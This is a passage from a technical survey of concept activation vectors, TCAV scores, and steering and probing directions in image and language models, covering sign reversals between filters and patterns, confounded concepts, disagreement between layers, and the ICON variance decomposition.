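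Even the size of the penalty $\lambda$ can determine the sign. Sadeghi and Becker study the family of directions $(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$, where $\Sigma_W$ is the within-class covariance and $I$ is the identity matrix. A larger $\lambda$ makes the direction depend less on the noise. In the example, the family is as follows.

| $\lambda$ | Direction | Angle from the shift | AUC | Directional derivative |
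|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (filter) | (1, −0.8) | 39° | 0.88 | −0.23 |
| 0.6 | (1, −0.5) | 27° | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | (1, −0.16) | 9° | 0.79 | +0.34 |
| Infinite (pattern) | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.76 | +0.50 |

An analyst who tuned $\lambda$ for accuracy would choose the wrong sign without any warning from the accuracy figures.

Changing the units of an activation can also change the sign of the derivative along the filter. Suppose we double the second activation and halve the weights that carry it to the next layer, so that the network's outputs stay the same. The filter becomes (1, −0.4) and the gradient becomes (0.5, 0.5), which makes the derivative along the filter positive. The derivative along the pattern remains 0.5.

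### Tests against a known shift

Pahde and colleagues added concepts to images to test which vector is closer to the true direction in real networks. They put timestamps on 1 percent of the melanoma pictures in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20 percent of one class of hand X-rays in a dataset for estimating bone age. They also used FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds, to build ten classes that each depended on a single part, such as the wings or the beak. For each image, they defined the true direction as the network's activations with the concept present minus its activations with the concept absent.

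At all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets, the pattern had a higher average cosine with the true direction than the SVM's filter did, though the filter was better at telling images with the concept from images without it. Part of the pattern's advantage comes from the method of measurement, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. The test also shows that the filter's error is large enough to matter in networks of ordinary size.

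The FunnyBirds networks had to use the defining parts, because every other part was random. Filters still underestimated this dependence in two of the three architectures. For wings in VGG16, the overall sensitivity was negative, the same reversal as in the numerical example.

They also retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV, to stop it relying on the artefact. In VGG16, the share of relevance that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 with the pattern, but stayed at 0.54 or above with every kind of filter. Although the pattern was the better direction, it didn't always give a better repair. The other two architectures showed hardly any difference on this measure, and in one of them the pattern lowered accuracy on clean skin images from 0.84 to 0.76.

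In language models too, the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for steering. Sadeghi and Becker measured both uses across their whole family of directions in three models, for the truthfulness of answers and the sentiment of reviews. They compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral sentences equally, so that a direction could not score higher merely because it was applied more strongly. Probing worked best with $\lambda$ near the average variance of an activation, where the AUC was 0.96 to 0.98, against 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times that variance, which gives directions much closer to the difference of means.

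For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27 to 56 percent better than the difference of means. This gain vanished in two models and shrank in the third when the researchers used the same kind of text for probing and steering, so it probably came from using different kinds. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports a similar trend on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, where results improved steadily as the direction moved from filter to pattern.

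Other findings suggest that the choice of method matters less. Wenkmann and Garreau report that different methods gave very similar CAVs. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), logistic regression and an SVM gave almost the same direction in the later layers. But both directions are filters, so their agreement doesn't show whether the pattern is similar too. In the same study, the difference of means detected an animal's sex poorly, with an AUC that never exceeded 0.77. The gap between filter and pattern depends on the correlations among the activations and on the penalty, which vary between networks.

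The filter and the pattern both take seconds to compute, so an analyst can check whether they give the same sign. If they don't, the pattern is a better indicator of what the concept does, provided the labels are not confounded. The filter is still better for detecting the concept in a particular input.

### Directions from counterfactual pairs

An analyst who can edit the concept into an input can get a direction more directly. The analyst runs the network on many photographs, each with and without a timestamp, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and averages the differences. Each skin lesion appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its effect cancels out. The result is still a difference of means, but the two groups differ only in the timestamp, as long as the edit changed nothing else.

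Because a handwritten 2 cannot be edited into a 3 without changing the handwriting, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, paired existing images, matching each 2 with a 3 to minimize the total distance between paired activations. They did this for ten concepts in 46 vision models, separately for each type of image. For numbers, the types were handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and rendered spheres. They measured the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the average difference of the other pairs.

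The differences agreed more than chance would predict in 99.1 percent of tests within one type of image and 52.2 percent of tests across types. In one vision model trained on labelled images, the direction from 2 to 3 failed to transfer in 8 of 12 combinations of image types, but in CLIP, which learns from images with captions, it transferred at least weakly in all 12. Directions for age and for dog versus horse transferred almost everywhere, perhaps because wrinkles and body shapes look much the same in any type of image.

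Every image appears in exactly one pair, so the average of the differences equals the difference of the two class means, however the analyst matches the images. Matching therefore doesn't remove other features from the direction, and if the 3s in a collection are bolder than the 2s, the direction will include boldness. Matching changes only how well the individual differences agree with each other. Removing the other features requires actually editing the images so that only the concept changes.

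The failures to transfer also mean that a single vector may not represent "three" in every input. A direction fitted on digits supports claims about digits, but before applying it to raised fingers, an analyst should check that a direction fitted on fingers points the same way.

### Different vectors that steer alike

Steering can fail to settle the choice, because more than one direction may change the output as expected. Some changes in the activations leave the output unchanged, as with the coloured shapes earlier. In the numerical example, a step along (1, −0.5) has no effect on the logit, because 0.5 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. Adding that vector to the pattern, (1, 0), gives (2, −0.5), and a step along either of these raises the logit by 0.5. We therefore cannot determine from this logit alone which of the two represents stripes.

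In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) state as a theorem that observing a model's output cannot distinguish between infinitely many steering vectors. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's output logits. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations changes the logits by approximately $\alpha J v$. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some nonzero vector $v_0$, then $J(v + c v_0) = Jv$ for every number $c$, so all the vectors $v + c v_0$ have the same effect on the logits, to this approximation.

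For a single logit, such vectors always exist, because $J$ has one row and leaves all but one of the $m$ dimensions free. For a language model with tens of thousands of logits, $J$ could in principle leave none. $J$ also changes from prompt to prompt, and $v_0$ would have to have no effect on any prompt's logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that few dimensions matter in practice, but their evidence is the covariance of the activations, not $J$. Using 200 prompts, they found 57 to 63 substantial dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. If each prompt supplied one vector, the count could not have exceeded 199. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the dimensions along which activations vary are the same as those that affect the logits.

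They tested the claim on that model and on Qwen2.5-3B by steering for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, and scoring the output with separate classifiers. Adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector changed the scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that they count as negligible. They then compared the difference of means with the direction of greatest variation. The two had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, and their effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. However, two vectors that point in partly opposite directions may also score alike because neither has much effect, and comparing two steered runs cannot rule that out.

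Adding a perpendicular vector hardly changed the trait classifiers' outputs, but it did change the logits, so it affected the later layers' computation. In Llama, steering for formality moved the logits by a distance of 119, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 64. For truthfulness in Qwen, the figures were 113 and 118.

Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these further shifts were smaller, at 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the results of steering with the original vector and with a random one. But two perpendicular vectors of equal length are $\sqrt{2}$ times that length apart, so a model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, which suggests that random vectors move its logits less than the steering vector does, though still a good deal.

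The valid part of the result is enough to rule out choosing a direction by steering alone. If steering with a vector changes the output as expected, this shows that some part of the vector matters, but not that the vector represents the concept. A component that doesn't affect the output won't distort an estimate of the effect, because it adds nothing to the directional derivative. But the component that a filter adds to cancel noise can distort the estimate, because it may strongly affect the output.

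Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) found experimental support for the warning from Barez and colleagues that steering can alter several features at once. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, they generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and split two language models' activations into features. Most features predicted only one of these properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed several others. An analyst who steers along a stripe direction should therefore measure the effect on spots, contrast and background before attributing a change in the zebra logit to stripes.

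## Measuring sensitivity along a direction, with stripes and zebras

Once an analyst has a direction for stripes, they can measure how the zebra logit changes as the activations move along it. Kim and colleagues based Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on this idea. The measurement is a gradient, so it depends on what the later layers compute, while a probe's accuracy does not. *ICON decomposition* (2026), a paper on finding the shortcuts that networks rely on, describes CAV methods as an attempt to close this gap between decodability and use.

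### From photographs to a score

The analyst collects photographs of striped things, such as fabrics or fences, along with random photographs and photographs of zebras. The photographs of striped things needn't come from the network's training data. The analyst runs the network on the striped and random photographs, fits a linear classifier that separates the two sets by their activations at layer $l$, and scales its weight vector to length 1. The result is the concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, for the concept $C$.

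The next step is to compute the directional derivative of the zebra logit for each zebra photograph $x$. With $k$ standing for the label "zebra", it is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v_C^l) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v_C^l.$$

The gradient varies from photograph to photograph, so the derivative does too. If the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), a gradient of (3, −2) gives a derivative of 0.2, and a gradient of (1, −2) gives −1.

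The TCAV score is the share of the zebra photographs $X_k$ with a positive derivative:

$$\text{TCAV score} = \frac{\text{number of photographs in } X_k \text{ with a positive derivative}}{\text{number of photographs in } X_k}.$$

If the derivative is positive for 80 of 100 zebra images, the score is 0.8. A score near 0.5 means a small step towards stripes has no consistent effect on the logit.

Any two sets of photographs yield a CAV, even two random sets, and that CAV can score high by chance. Swapping the sets reverses the vector and turns a score of 0.9 into 0.1, so random CAVs score about 0.5 on average. A single random CAV may still score far from 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that even with a real concept, an analyst may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

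Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times, with a fresh random set each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average score differs from 0.5. For $s$ runs with average score $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{T} - 0.5}{\sigma_T / \sqrt{s}}.$$

They halve the significance threshold to correct for multiple tests and discard the CAVs that fail. With 500 runs, a CAV can pass even if its average score is very close to 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, an average of 0.52 is more than four standard errors from 0.5. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) use 30 runs and compare the scores with those of CAVs fitted to pairs of random sets. The random-set scores often average very close to 0.5.

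A variant called the *relative CAV* replaces the random photographs with examples of related concepts. For example, the analyst can train the classifier to distinguish striped photographs from dotted and meshed ones. The score then measures sensitivity to stripes as opposed to dots and mesh.

### Results on ordinary networks

Kim and colleagues applied the procedure to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two widely used image classifiers. For zebras, they compared stripes with other textures such as dots. Dots also scored high at one middle layer of GoogLeNet, but the significance test rejected those CAVs. In every layer where CAVs passed the test, stripes were the most important texture. "Red" also scored high for fire engines, and "female" for aprons, although neither network had been trained to recognise gender.

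The method works on a finished network without retraining, so the analyst can choose the concept after training. The score describes a whole class instead of a single photograph, and the method needs few examples. Using 30 pictures of each concept from an image search, Kim and colleagues found that arms mattered more to the label "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to activate the network's dumbbell neuron included an arm holding the weight.

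*Probing the Probes* (2025) offers some evidence that irrelevant concepts do not routinely get high scores. It computed the score of the concept "dog" for all 1,000 classes of a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Scores were clearly positive for the dog breeds and mostly close to 0.5 elsewhere. The test is easy because few concepts are as closely tied to a class as "dog" is to "corgi".

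An expert might use the scores to explain a network's errors. Kim and colleagues tested a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high score for grade 1, and the network often graded mild cases as moderate. Giving the aneurysms too much weight could explain this error, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give them less weight for grade 1. However, nobody tested this explanation by removing the aneurysms from the images.

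### The caption experiment

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks for which they knew roughly what the right answer was. They captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and varied the probability $p$ that a random word replaced the correct caption. At $p = 0$ every caption was correct, so a network could learn the task from the captions alone, while at $p = 1$ the captions were random and therefore useless for the task.

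They trained four networks at different noise levels and measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. If a network had relied on the caption, its accuracy should fall. For TCAV, they fitted one CAV to the pictures of each class and another to the captions, with all the other pixels shuffled.

For cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions and had high scores for the picture. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions and the picture's score both increased with the noise level. Kim and colleagues describe the match as close, but they show it in a graph and give no correlation coefficient. The graph covers two classes and four networks, so there are at most eight points to compare.

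The accuracy test is also imperfect, because a network that classifies cabs correctly without captions may still misclassify a cab that has a misleading caption. Writing "cucumber" under a cab would have tested that directly. The experiment therefore shows that the scores can track a large shift from one cue to another, but it does not show how well they detect a weaker cue that the network uses alongside a strong one.

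TCAV did better than the main alternative at the time, saliency maps, which highlight the pixels an output is most sensitive to. When 50 people looked at saliency maps for two of these networks, they identified the more important cue 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### What the derivative leaves out

A derivative describes how the logit responds to a vanishingly small change, and the logit may respond differently to a large one, such as removing the stripes from a photograph. Suppose $s$ is the strength of the stripes at some layer, and the zebra logit contains the term 5 × min($s$, 1), which stops growing once $s$ reaches 1. On a zebra with $s = 3$, a small change in $s$ has no effect, so the derivative is 0, but removing the stripes ($s = 0$) would lower the logit by 5.

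If all the zebras have clear stripes, every derivative in this example is 0 and so is the TCAV score, because the score counts only positive values. A concept that lowers the logit of every zebra would get the same score. In a real layer, the CAV usually has other components that slightly affect the logit, and these would determine the derivative's sign. The problem is worse if the analyst differentiates the probability instead of the logit, since a probability close to 1 hardly changes even when the logit does.

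The step may also lead to activations that no photograph produces. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero, so they never output negative activations. If a CAV has a negative entry for an activation that is currently zero, a step along the CAV makes that activation negative. The later layers still compute an output from the negative value, and the derivative includes its effect. In experiments that moved activations along CAVs, Nicolson and colleagues typically limited the step to 1 percent of the average length of the activation vectors, to stay near realistic values. A shorter step doesn't help in this example, because a step of any length makes the activation negative.

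Finally, the score uses only the sign of each derivative and ignores its size. Suppose one concept has a derivative of 0.001 for all 100 zebras, and another has a derivative of 5 for 60 of them and −0.1 for the other 40. The first concept scores 1 and the second scores 0.6, although the second has an average derivative of 2.96, nearly 3,000 times as large. Kim and colleagues note that one could use a measure that includes size. Computing the score already requires the derivatives, so an analyst can report their average and spread next to it.

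### Why the score is 0 or 1 near the output

The loss of size is most obvious when everything after the chosen layer is linear. The logit is then $h_{l,k}(a) = w_k \cdot a + b_k$, where $a$ stands for the activations. The gradient of this function is $w_k$, whatever the photograph, so the derivative is

$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = w_k \cdot v_C^l$$

for every zebra. If this number is positive, all zebras count and the score is exactly 1. Otherwise the score is exactly 0. A derivative of 0.000001 gives the same score as a derivative of 10.

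Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove this and note that it applies to many common image networks, which average their last feature maps and then compute the logits as weighted sums. They consider the result useful because one dot product replaces a gradient computation for every photograph. Nicolson and colleagues instead take it as a reason not to compute TCAV scores at such layers.

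Besides the loss of size, there is another reason to avoid linear layers. Suppose the concept direction is the difference of means, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. At a linear layer, $w_k \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0)$ is the average zebra logit of the striped photographs minus that of the comparison photographs. The score is therefore 1 if striped photographs get higher zebra logits on average, and 0 if they don't. This comparison requires no gradient, and it shows only an association between stripes and the output, which confounding can produce.

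One check in *E-TCAV* illustrates the danger. Aslam and colleagues trained networks to tell whether people in photographs have blond hair, and tested the concept "necktie". In their data, fewer than 1 percent of blond people wear a necktie. "Necktie" scored 1 for the label "not blond" at the last layer, and they took this as evidence that the CAV had captured the right direction. But any accurate classifier of hair colour would get the same score, even if it ignored neckties, because people in neckties are rarely blond and so would get higher "not blond" logits on average.

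### What the significance test covers

The 500 runs use different random photographs but the same concept photographs. The t-test therefore shows that the score does not depend on the choice of random photographs, but it can't rule out that the score comes from an accident in the choice of concept photographs.

Suppose an analyst picks 30 photographs at random, calls them a concept, and tests it at a linear layer with the difference of means. In each run, the score is 1 if these photographs have a higher average zebra logit than 30 fresh random ones, and 0 if they have a lower one. Over many runs, the average score is the share of random sets with a lower average logit than the chosen set. Because the chosen set is itself random, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 runs, the test rejects an average score of 0.5 whenever the share lies outside roughly 0.45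 to 0.55, so about 90 percent of such meaningless concepts would count as significant.

At earlier layers the gradient varies between photographs, and the scores are less extreme. But every run still uses the same concept photographs and is affected by their chance features. Comparing the scores with those of random CAVs, as Nicolson and colleagues do, does not remove the problem if the test treats runs that share concept photographs as independent. A better check is to put many random sets of photographs through the full set of runs, each in place of the concept photographs, and see whether the average score for stripes is more extreme than almost all of the random sets' averages. The analyst can also repeat the procedure with a second collection of striped photographs.

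### Contradictory scores across layers

The measured sensitivity can depend on which layer the analyst chooses. Nicolson and colleagues studied this with Elements, a set of computer-drawn images of coloured and textured shapes. They trained a small network to recognise combinations such as "solid red squares". For that class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next. Probe failure does not explain the contradiction, because a linear classifier could detect the shapes with more than 93 percent accuracy at each of the layers tested.

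They found a similar pattern for stripes in ResNet-50, a network trained on ImageNet. Stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer, but the network appeared insensitive to stripes at earlier layers. Linear classifiers detected stripes at all these layers with more than 96 percent accuracy.

To measure how common such conflicts are, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score for each concept-class pair. The consistency score is $|2(q - 0.5)|$, where $q$ is the share of layers at which the TCAV score is above the average for random CAVs. It is 1 when all layers fall on the same side of that average and 0 when they split evenly. A consistency of 0.5 or less means that at least a quarter of the layers fall on the opposite side from the rest.

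| | Elements | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of concept and class | 690 | 96 |
| Mean consistency | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Consistency of 0.5 or less | 23% | 14% |
| Consistency of 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The ImageNet figures cover eight layers, and tossing a coin for each would give a mean of about 0.27. Layers therefore agree far more often than they would by chance, but an analyst who tests only one layer runs a real risk of getting an answer that testing another layer would reverse.

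Nicolson and colleagues also prove that contradictions between layers are hard to avoid. A CAV at one layer can have the same effect as a CAV at a later layer on every input only if the function between the layers is the sum of a linear function and one that repeats exactly with each step along the first CAV. Ordinary networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. They suggest that different layers represent different components of a concept, in which case the scores at two layers would measure sensitivity to different components. The images they generated to match the CAVs for "car" contained box-like shapes for early layers and recognisable parts of cars for later layers.

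The choice of direction explains some of the disagreement. Aslam and colleagues compared scores at the last layer before the logits with scores at each of the five layers before it, and defined agreement as 1 minus the average difference in score. For ResNet-50 on skin images, agreement three layers back was 0.99 with the difference of means and 0.76 with an SVM (which gives a filter). For a language model that detects toxic comments, agreement was 1.00 at all five layers with the difference of means and between 0.44 and 0.70 with the SVM. But for ResNet-50 on stripes in zebras and big cats, agreement three layers back was higher with the SVM (0.80) than with the difference of means (0.63), and five layers back it was below 0.5 with both methods.

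Agreement between layers is limited evidence that a sensitivity score is right. In the necktie test, the difference of means gave a score of exactly 1 at every layer tested in all three image networks, but the same confounding could have produced all of those scores. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting CAVs at several layers. If the scores conflict, the analyst should report the conflict rather than pick the layer with the clearest result.

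### A smoother score

Part of the instability comes from counting positive derivatives, because a derivative at or near zero can change sign from run to run even when the CAV is precise. Wenkmann and Garreau divide a fixed set of random photographs among several runs and average the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a smooth function and use all the photographs for a single CAV. Let $S_i$ be the derivative for the $i$-th of $m$ zebras, and $\tau_i$ the standard deviation that this derivative would have if the analyst redrew the photographs behind the CAV. The new score is

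$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The constant $\kappa$ sets how steep the rise is, and a very large $\kappa$ brings back the original score. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau_i = 0.1$, a derivative of 0.02 contributes 0.58 and a derivative of −0.02 contributes 0.42. The original score would count them as 1 and 0. A derivative of 0.3 still contributes 0.999.

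Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each contribution is the probability that the true derivative is positive, provided the estimated derivatives are normally distributed and the analyst has no prior expectation about them. Setting $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$ gives the same expected score as averaging $s$ separate runs, with about a third less variance. They tested the method on bird photographs with ten attributes and ten classes, redrawing the CAV 250 times in each setting. The original score consistently varied the most.

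The smooth score fixes the instability, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect. It compares each derivative with the uncertainty in the CAV, which shrinks as the analyst adds photographs. With $\kappa = 1$ and enough photographs, even a derivative of 0.001 will contribute nearly 1. Smoothing also hardly changed the ranking of concepts in the bird experiment. The results changed considerably with a reference direction that gave each species equal weight and so depended less on which species tend to have an attribute. Schnoor and colleagues conclude that smoothing cannot remove confounding from the direction itself.

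### Deliberate manipulation

Someone can also manipulate the score without changing the network. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, made small changes to the concept photographs that shifted the CAV, so that stripes appeared unimportant for recognising zebras and corgis appeared important for recognising honeycomb. The changes worked moderately well even on networks they weren't designed for. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the CAV also depends strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of comparison examples, and that an attacker can push scores towards 0 or 1 by manipulating the vector.

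These attacks matter most when a network's developer supplies both the scores and the photographs used to compute them. An outside auditor should collect concept and comparison photographs independently and recompute the scores. If the two sets of photographs give very different scores, the auditor should find out why before relying on either.

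## Separating a concept from the concepts it is correlated with

Suppose an analyst collects photographs of stripes, and most of them show zebras. Many will also contain horse-shaped bodies and grassland. A probe can use all three features to tell these photographs from random ones, and a concept direction computed from the photographs will partly represent grassland. If the zebra logit rises along that direction, the analyst doesn't know which of the three features is responsible.

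### Correlation in the training data and in the auditing dataset

A correlation in the training data can change what the network learns. If nearly all the zebras in its training photographs stood on grassland, the network may have learned to rely on grassland to recognize zebras, which is the kind of shortcut an auditor wants to find. A correlation in the auditing dataset doesn't change the network, but it misleads the auditor, because a concept the network ignores will look important if it occurs together with one the network uses.

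Networks tend to learn the simplest predictive cue, as Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. The data that developers hold back for testing often contain the same correlation, so the network's accuracy looks good until someone uses it elsewhere. If every horse in an auditing dataset from the same source also has a tag, the dataset can't show whether the network relies on the horse or the tag. Although a finished network's training data are fixed, the auditor can usually choose other examples for the audit.

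Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can appear to detect a concept that is absent from a representation. They made a representation that contained only the feature for the network's main task, then trained a probe on it to predict a different concept. When the concept and the task label were unrelated, the probe was about 50 percent accurate, which is chance. Its accuracy rose with the correlation between the two, because it could use the task feature to predict the concept. If the two labels agree in 90 percent of examples, for instance, a probe that uses only the task label is 90 percent accurate on the concept. Testing on held-out examples doesn't expose the error if they have the same correlation.

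### How a direction absorbs a correlated concept

The difference of means also includes the effect of any feature that goes together with the concept, such as grassland. Suppose stripes add a vector $u$ to the activations and grassland adds a vector $v$. If 80 percent of the striped photographs and 30 percent of the plain ones show grassland, then

$$\mu_1 - \mu_0 = u + (0.8 - 0.3)\,v = u + 0.5\,v.$$

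Subtraction cancels only the features that are equally common in both groups. Let $u$ be (1, 0), let $v$ be (0, 1), and let the gradient of the zebra logit be (0, 2), so that the logit depends on grassland but not on stripes. The directional derivative along the "stripe" direction (1, 0.5) is then 1. Collecting more photographs in the same way won't help, because the 0.5 stays the same.

A probe's weights can be less contaminated than the difference of means in this case. If the activations vary little for other reasons, the first is almost enough to detect the stripes, so the probe gives the second little weight. With a noise variance of 0.01 in each activation, the best separator is about (1, 0.026) and the derivative falls to 0.05. With a noise variance of 1, the separator is about (1, 0.42), almost as contaminated as the difference of means. The TCAV score is 1 for all three directions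 because it depends only on the derivative's sign.

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed a difference-of-means direction independently for each of 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", got similar directions. When they used the "necktie" direction to edit faces in an image generator, it added moustaches and eyeglasses as well as neckties.

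CAVs can also reflect less obvious associations. Nicolson and colleagues found that the CAV for "sidewalk" in an ImageNet network was most similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of their hedge photographs showed a hedge beside a path. In Elements, their set of computer-drawn shapes, each shape has only one colour. The CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", so a score for red also measures the effect of not being blue.

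### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues used Elements to test how such a correlation affects TCAV scores. They trained networks on three versions of the images. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, though they could also be blue or green. In the third, every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs for the same concept.

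The test class was "striped triangles", for which colour is irrelevant. In the first network, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the second network classified all of them correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that this network probably did not use red, and that the high score came from the overlap between the CAVs.

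The perfect accuracy shows that the network doesn't need red to detect a striped triangle, because a network that did would have missed the blue and green ones. Red could still have a smaller effect. Suppose a striped triangle raises the logit by 10 and the colour red raises it by another 0.5. The network would still label every image correctly, and a TCAV score of 1 for red would be accurate. Training could have produced such an effect, because in the second version a striped red shape is always a striped triangle. Red was therefore evidence for the label during training, and relying on it a little would cause no errors on test images drawn by the same rule.

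The auditing data had the same correlation as the training data. Each positive example for "red" showed four red shapes, and in the second version all four had to be triangles. The experiment therefore changed both datasets together, and either change could explain the high score. Two further tests would separate these explanations. The first is to fit the red direction on red shapes of every kind and see whether the score falls. The second is to recolour a striped blue triangle red, which gives an image that could have appeared in the second network's training data, and compare the logits.

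### Negative examples in a melanoma classifier

The negative images used to fit a CAV can also bring in unwanted features. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma (AUC 0.91) and fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, using 70 images per concept. The CAV classifiers were only 50 to 65 percent accurate when the negatives were random skin images. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 percent when the negatives were images that experts had labelled as lacking the structure.

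Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, yet among the more accurate CAVs, the one for regular structures was most similar to the one for irregular structures (a cosine of 0.11). Its cosine with every other CAV was zero or negative. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the shared negatives caused it. Both CAVs point away from the same group of images, so both include whatever distinguishes lesions with visible vessels from lesions without them.

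Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of CAVs could give meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts, even though the scores looked plausible. Many had the same sign at every layer, and the irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. This agreement with medical knowledge is weak evidence that the scores are meaningful, because irregular features are more common in melanomas, so a direction that only picked up other signs of melanoma would also score high.

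### Dividing a layer's variance among concepts

All the methods so far score one concept at a time. *ICON decomposition* proposes a method, ICON, that scores concepts together. It estimates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome, such as the correct diagnosis. ICON includes the outcome as a stand-in for the legitimate signs of disease, which nobody has labelled.

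The calculation has two steps. In the first, a standard technique called partial least squares finds the weighted sum of the activations and the weighted sum of the concepts that have the largest covariance with each other. It subtracts both from the data and looks for the next such pair, stopping when a new pair would account for less than 1 percent of the total squared covariance. In the second step, ICON takes each weighted sum of activations and divides its variance among the concepts. It starts with the concept that has the largest weight in the pair, credits it with all the variance it can explain, and credits each later concept only with what it adds. The shares satisfy

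$$\sum_k \operatorname{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma_l^2 = 1,$$

where $\operatorname{Imp}(c_k)$ is the total share of concept $k$ (with the outcome counted as one of the concepts) and $\sigma_l^2$ is the share that none of them explains.

Suppose patients' sex explains 50 percent of the variance in a network's logit, which depends on it. Sex also has a correlation of 0.6 with income, so income would explain 18 percent if scored alone. ICON attributes variance to sex first, after which income explains nothing more, so its share is zero.

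The researchers tested this on simple computer-drawn images with 100 candidate concepts. Only 15 influenced the images. The other 85 had a true importance of zero, though 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. Because the researchers had written the rules that generated the images, they could calculate how much of each layer's variance each concept caused. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. ICON's error, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two layers before the output, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. At the logit, one alternative was slightly better (0.14 against 0.15). The linear probe's scores for irrelevant concepts were 8 to 12 times as high at a correlation of 0.6 as at zero, while ICON's were at most 1.2 times as high.

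The comparison somewhat favours ICON because it defines true importance as a share of variance, which ICON estimates but a probe's accuracy does not measure. ICON's error of 0.34 also means it assigned about a third of the total importance to the wrong concepts.

### An artefact the network never saw

In the second test, the researchers removed every skin image with a microscope-lens artefact and trained a melanoma classifier on the rest, so the network could not have learned the artefact as a sign of melanoma. They then audited the same network on nine datasets in which they had inserted the artefact into some of the melanoma images. The correlation between artefact and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94 across these datasets.

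The probe's score for the artefact rose with the correlation, up to 12 percent of the total for the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses on the list (an equal share would be 5.6 percent). ICON's score stayed below 1 percent in the last two layers. The probe's score rose because those layers separate melanomas from other diagnoses. When most melanomas in the auditing dataset have the artefact and no other images do, a probe can find the artefact by finding the melanomas. The probe's score correctly measures how detectable the artefact is in that dataset, but it doesn't measure how important the artefact is to the network.

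Difference-of-means directions failed a similar test. The researchers took a network that did rely on the lens artefact and audited it for a timestamp, which appeared in none of the training images but often appeared with the lens in the auditing data. TCAV gave the timestamp about 9 percent when it used the difference of means, and its results ranged from 0.5 to 11 percent when it used a probe's weights. ICON again gave the timestamp less than 1 percent.

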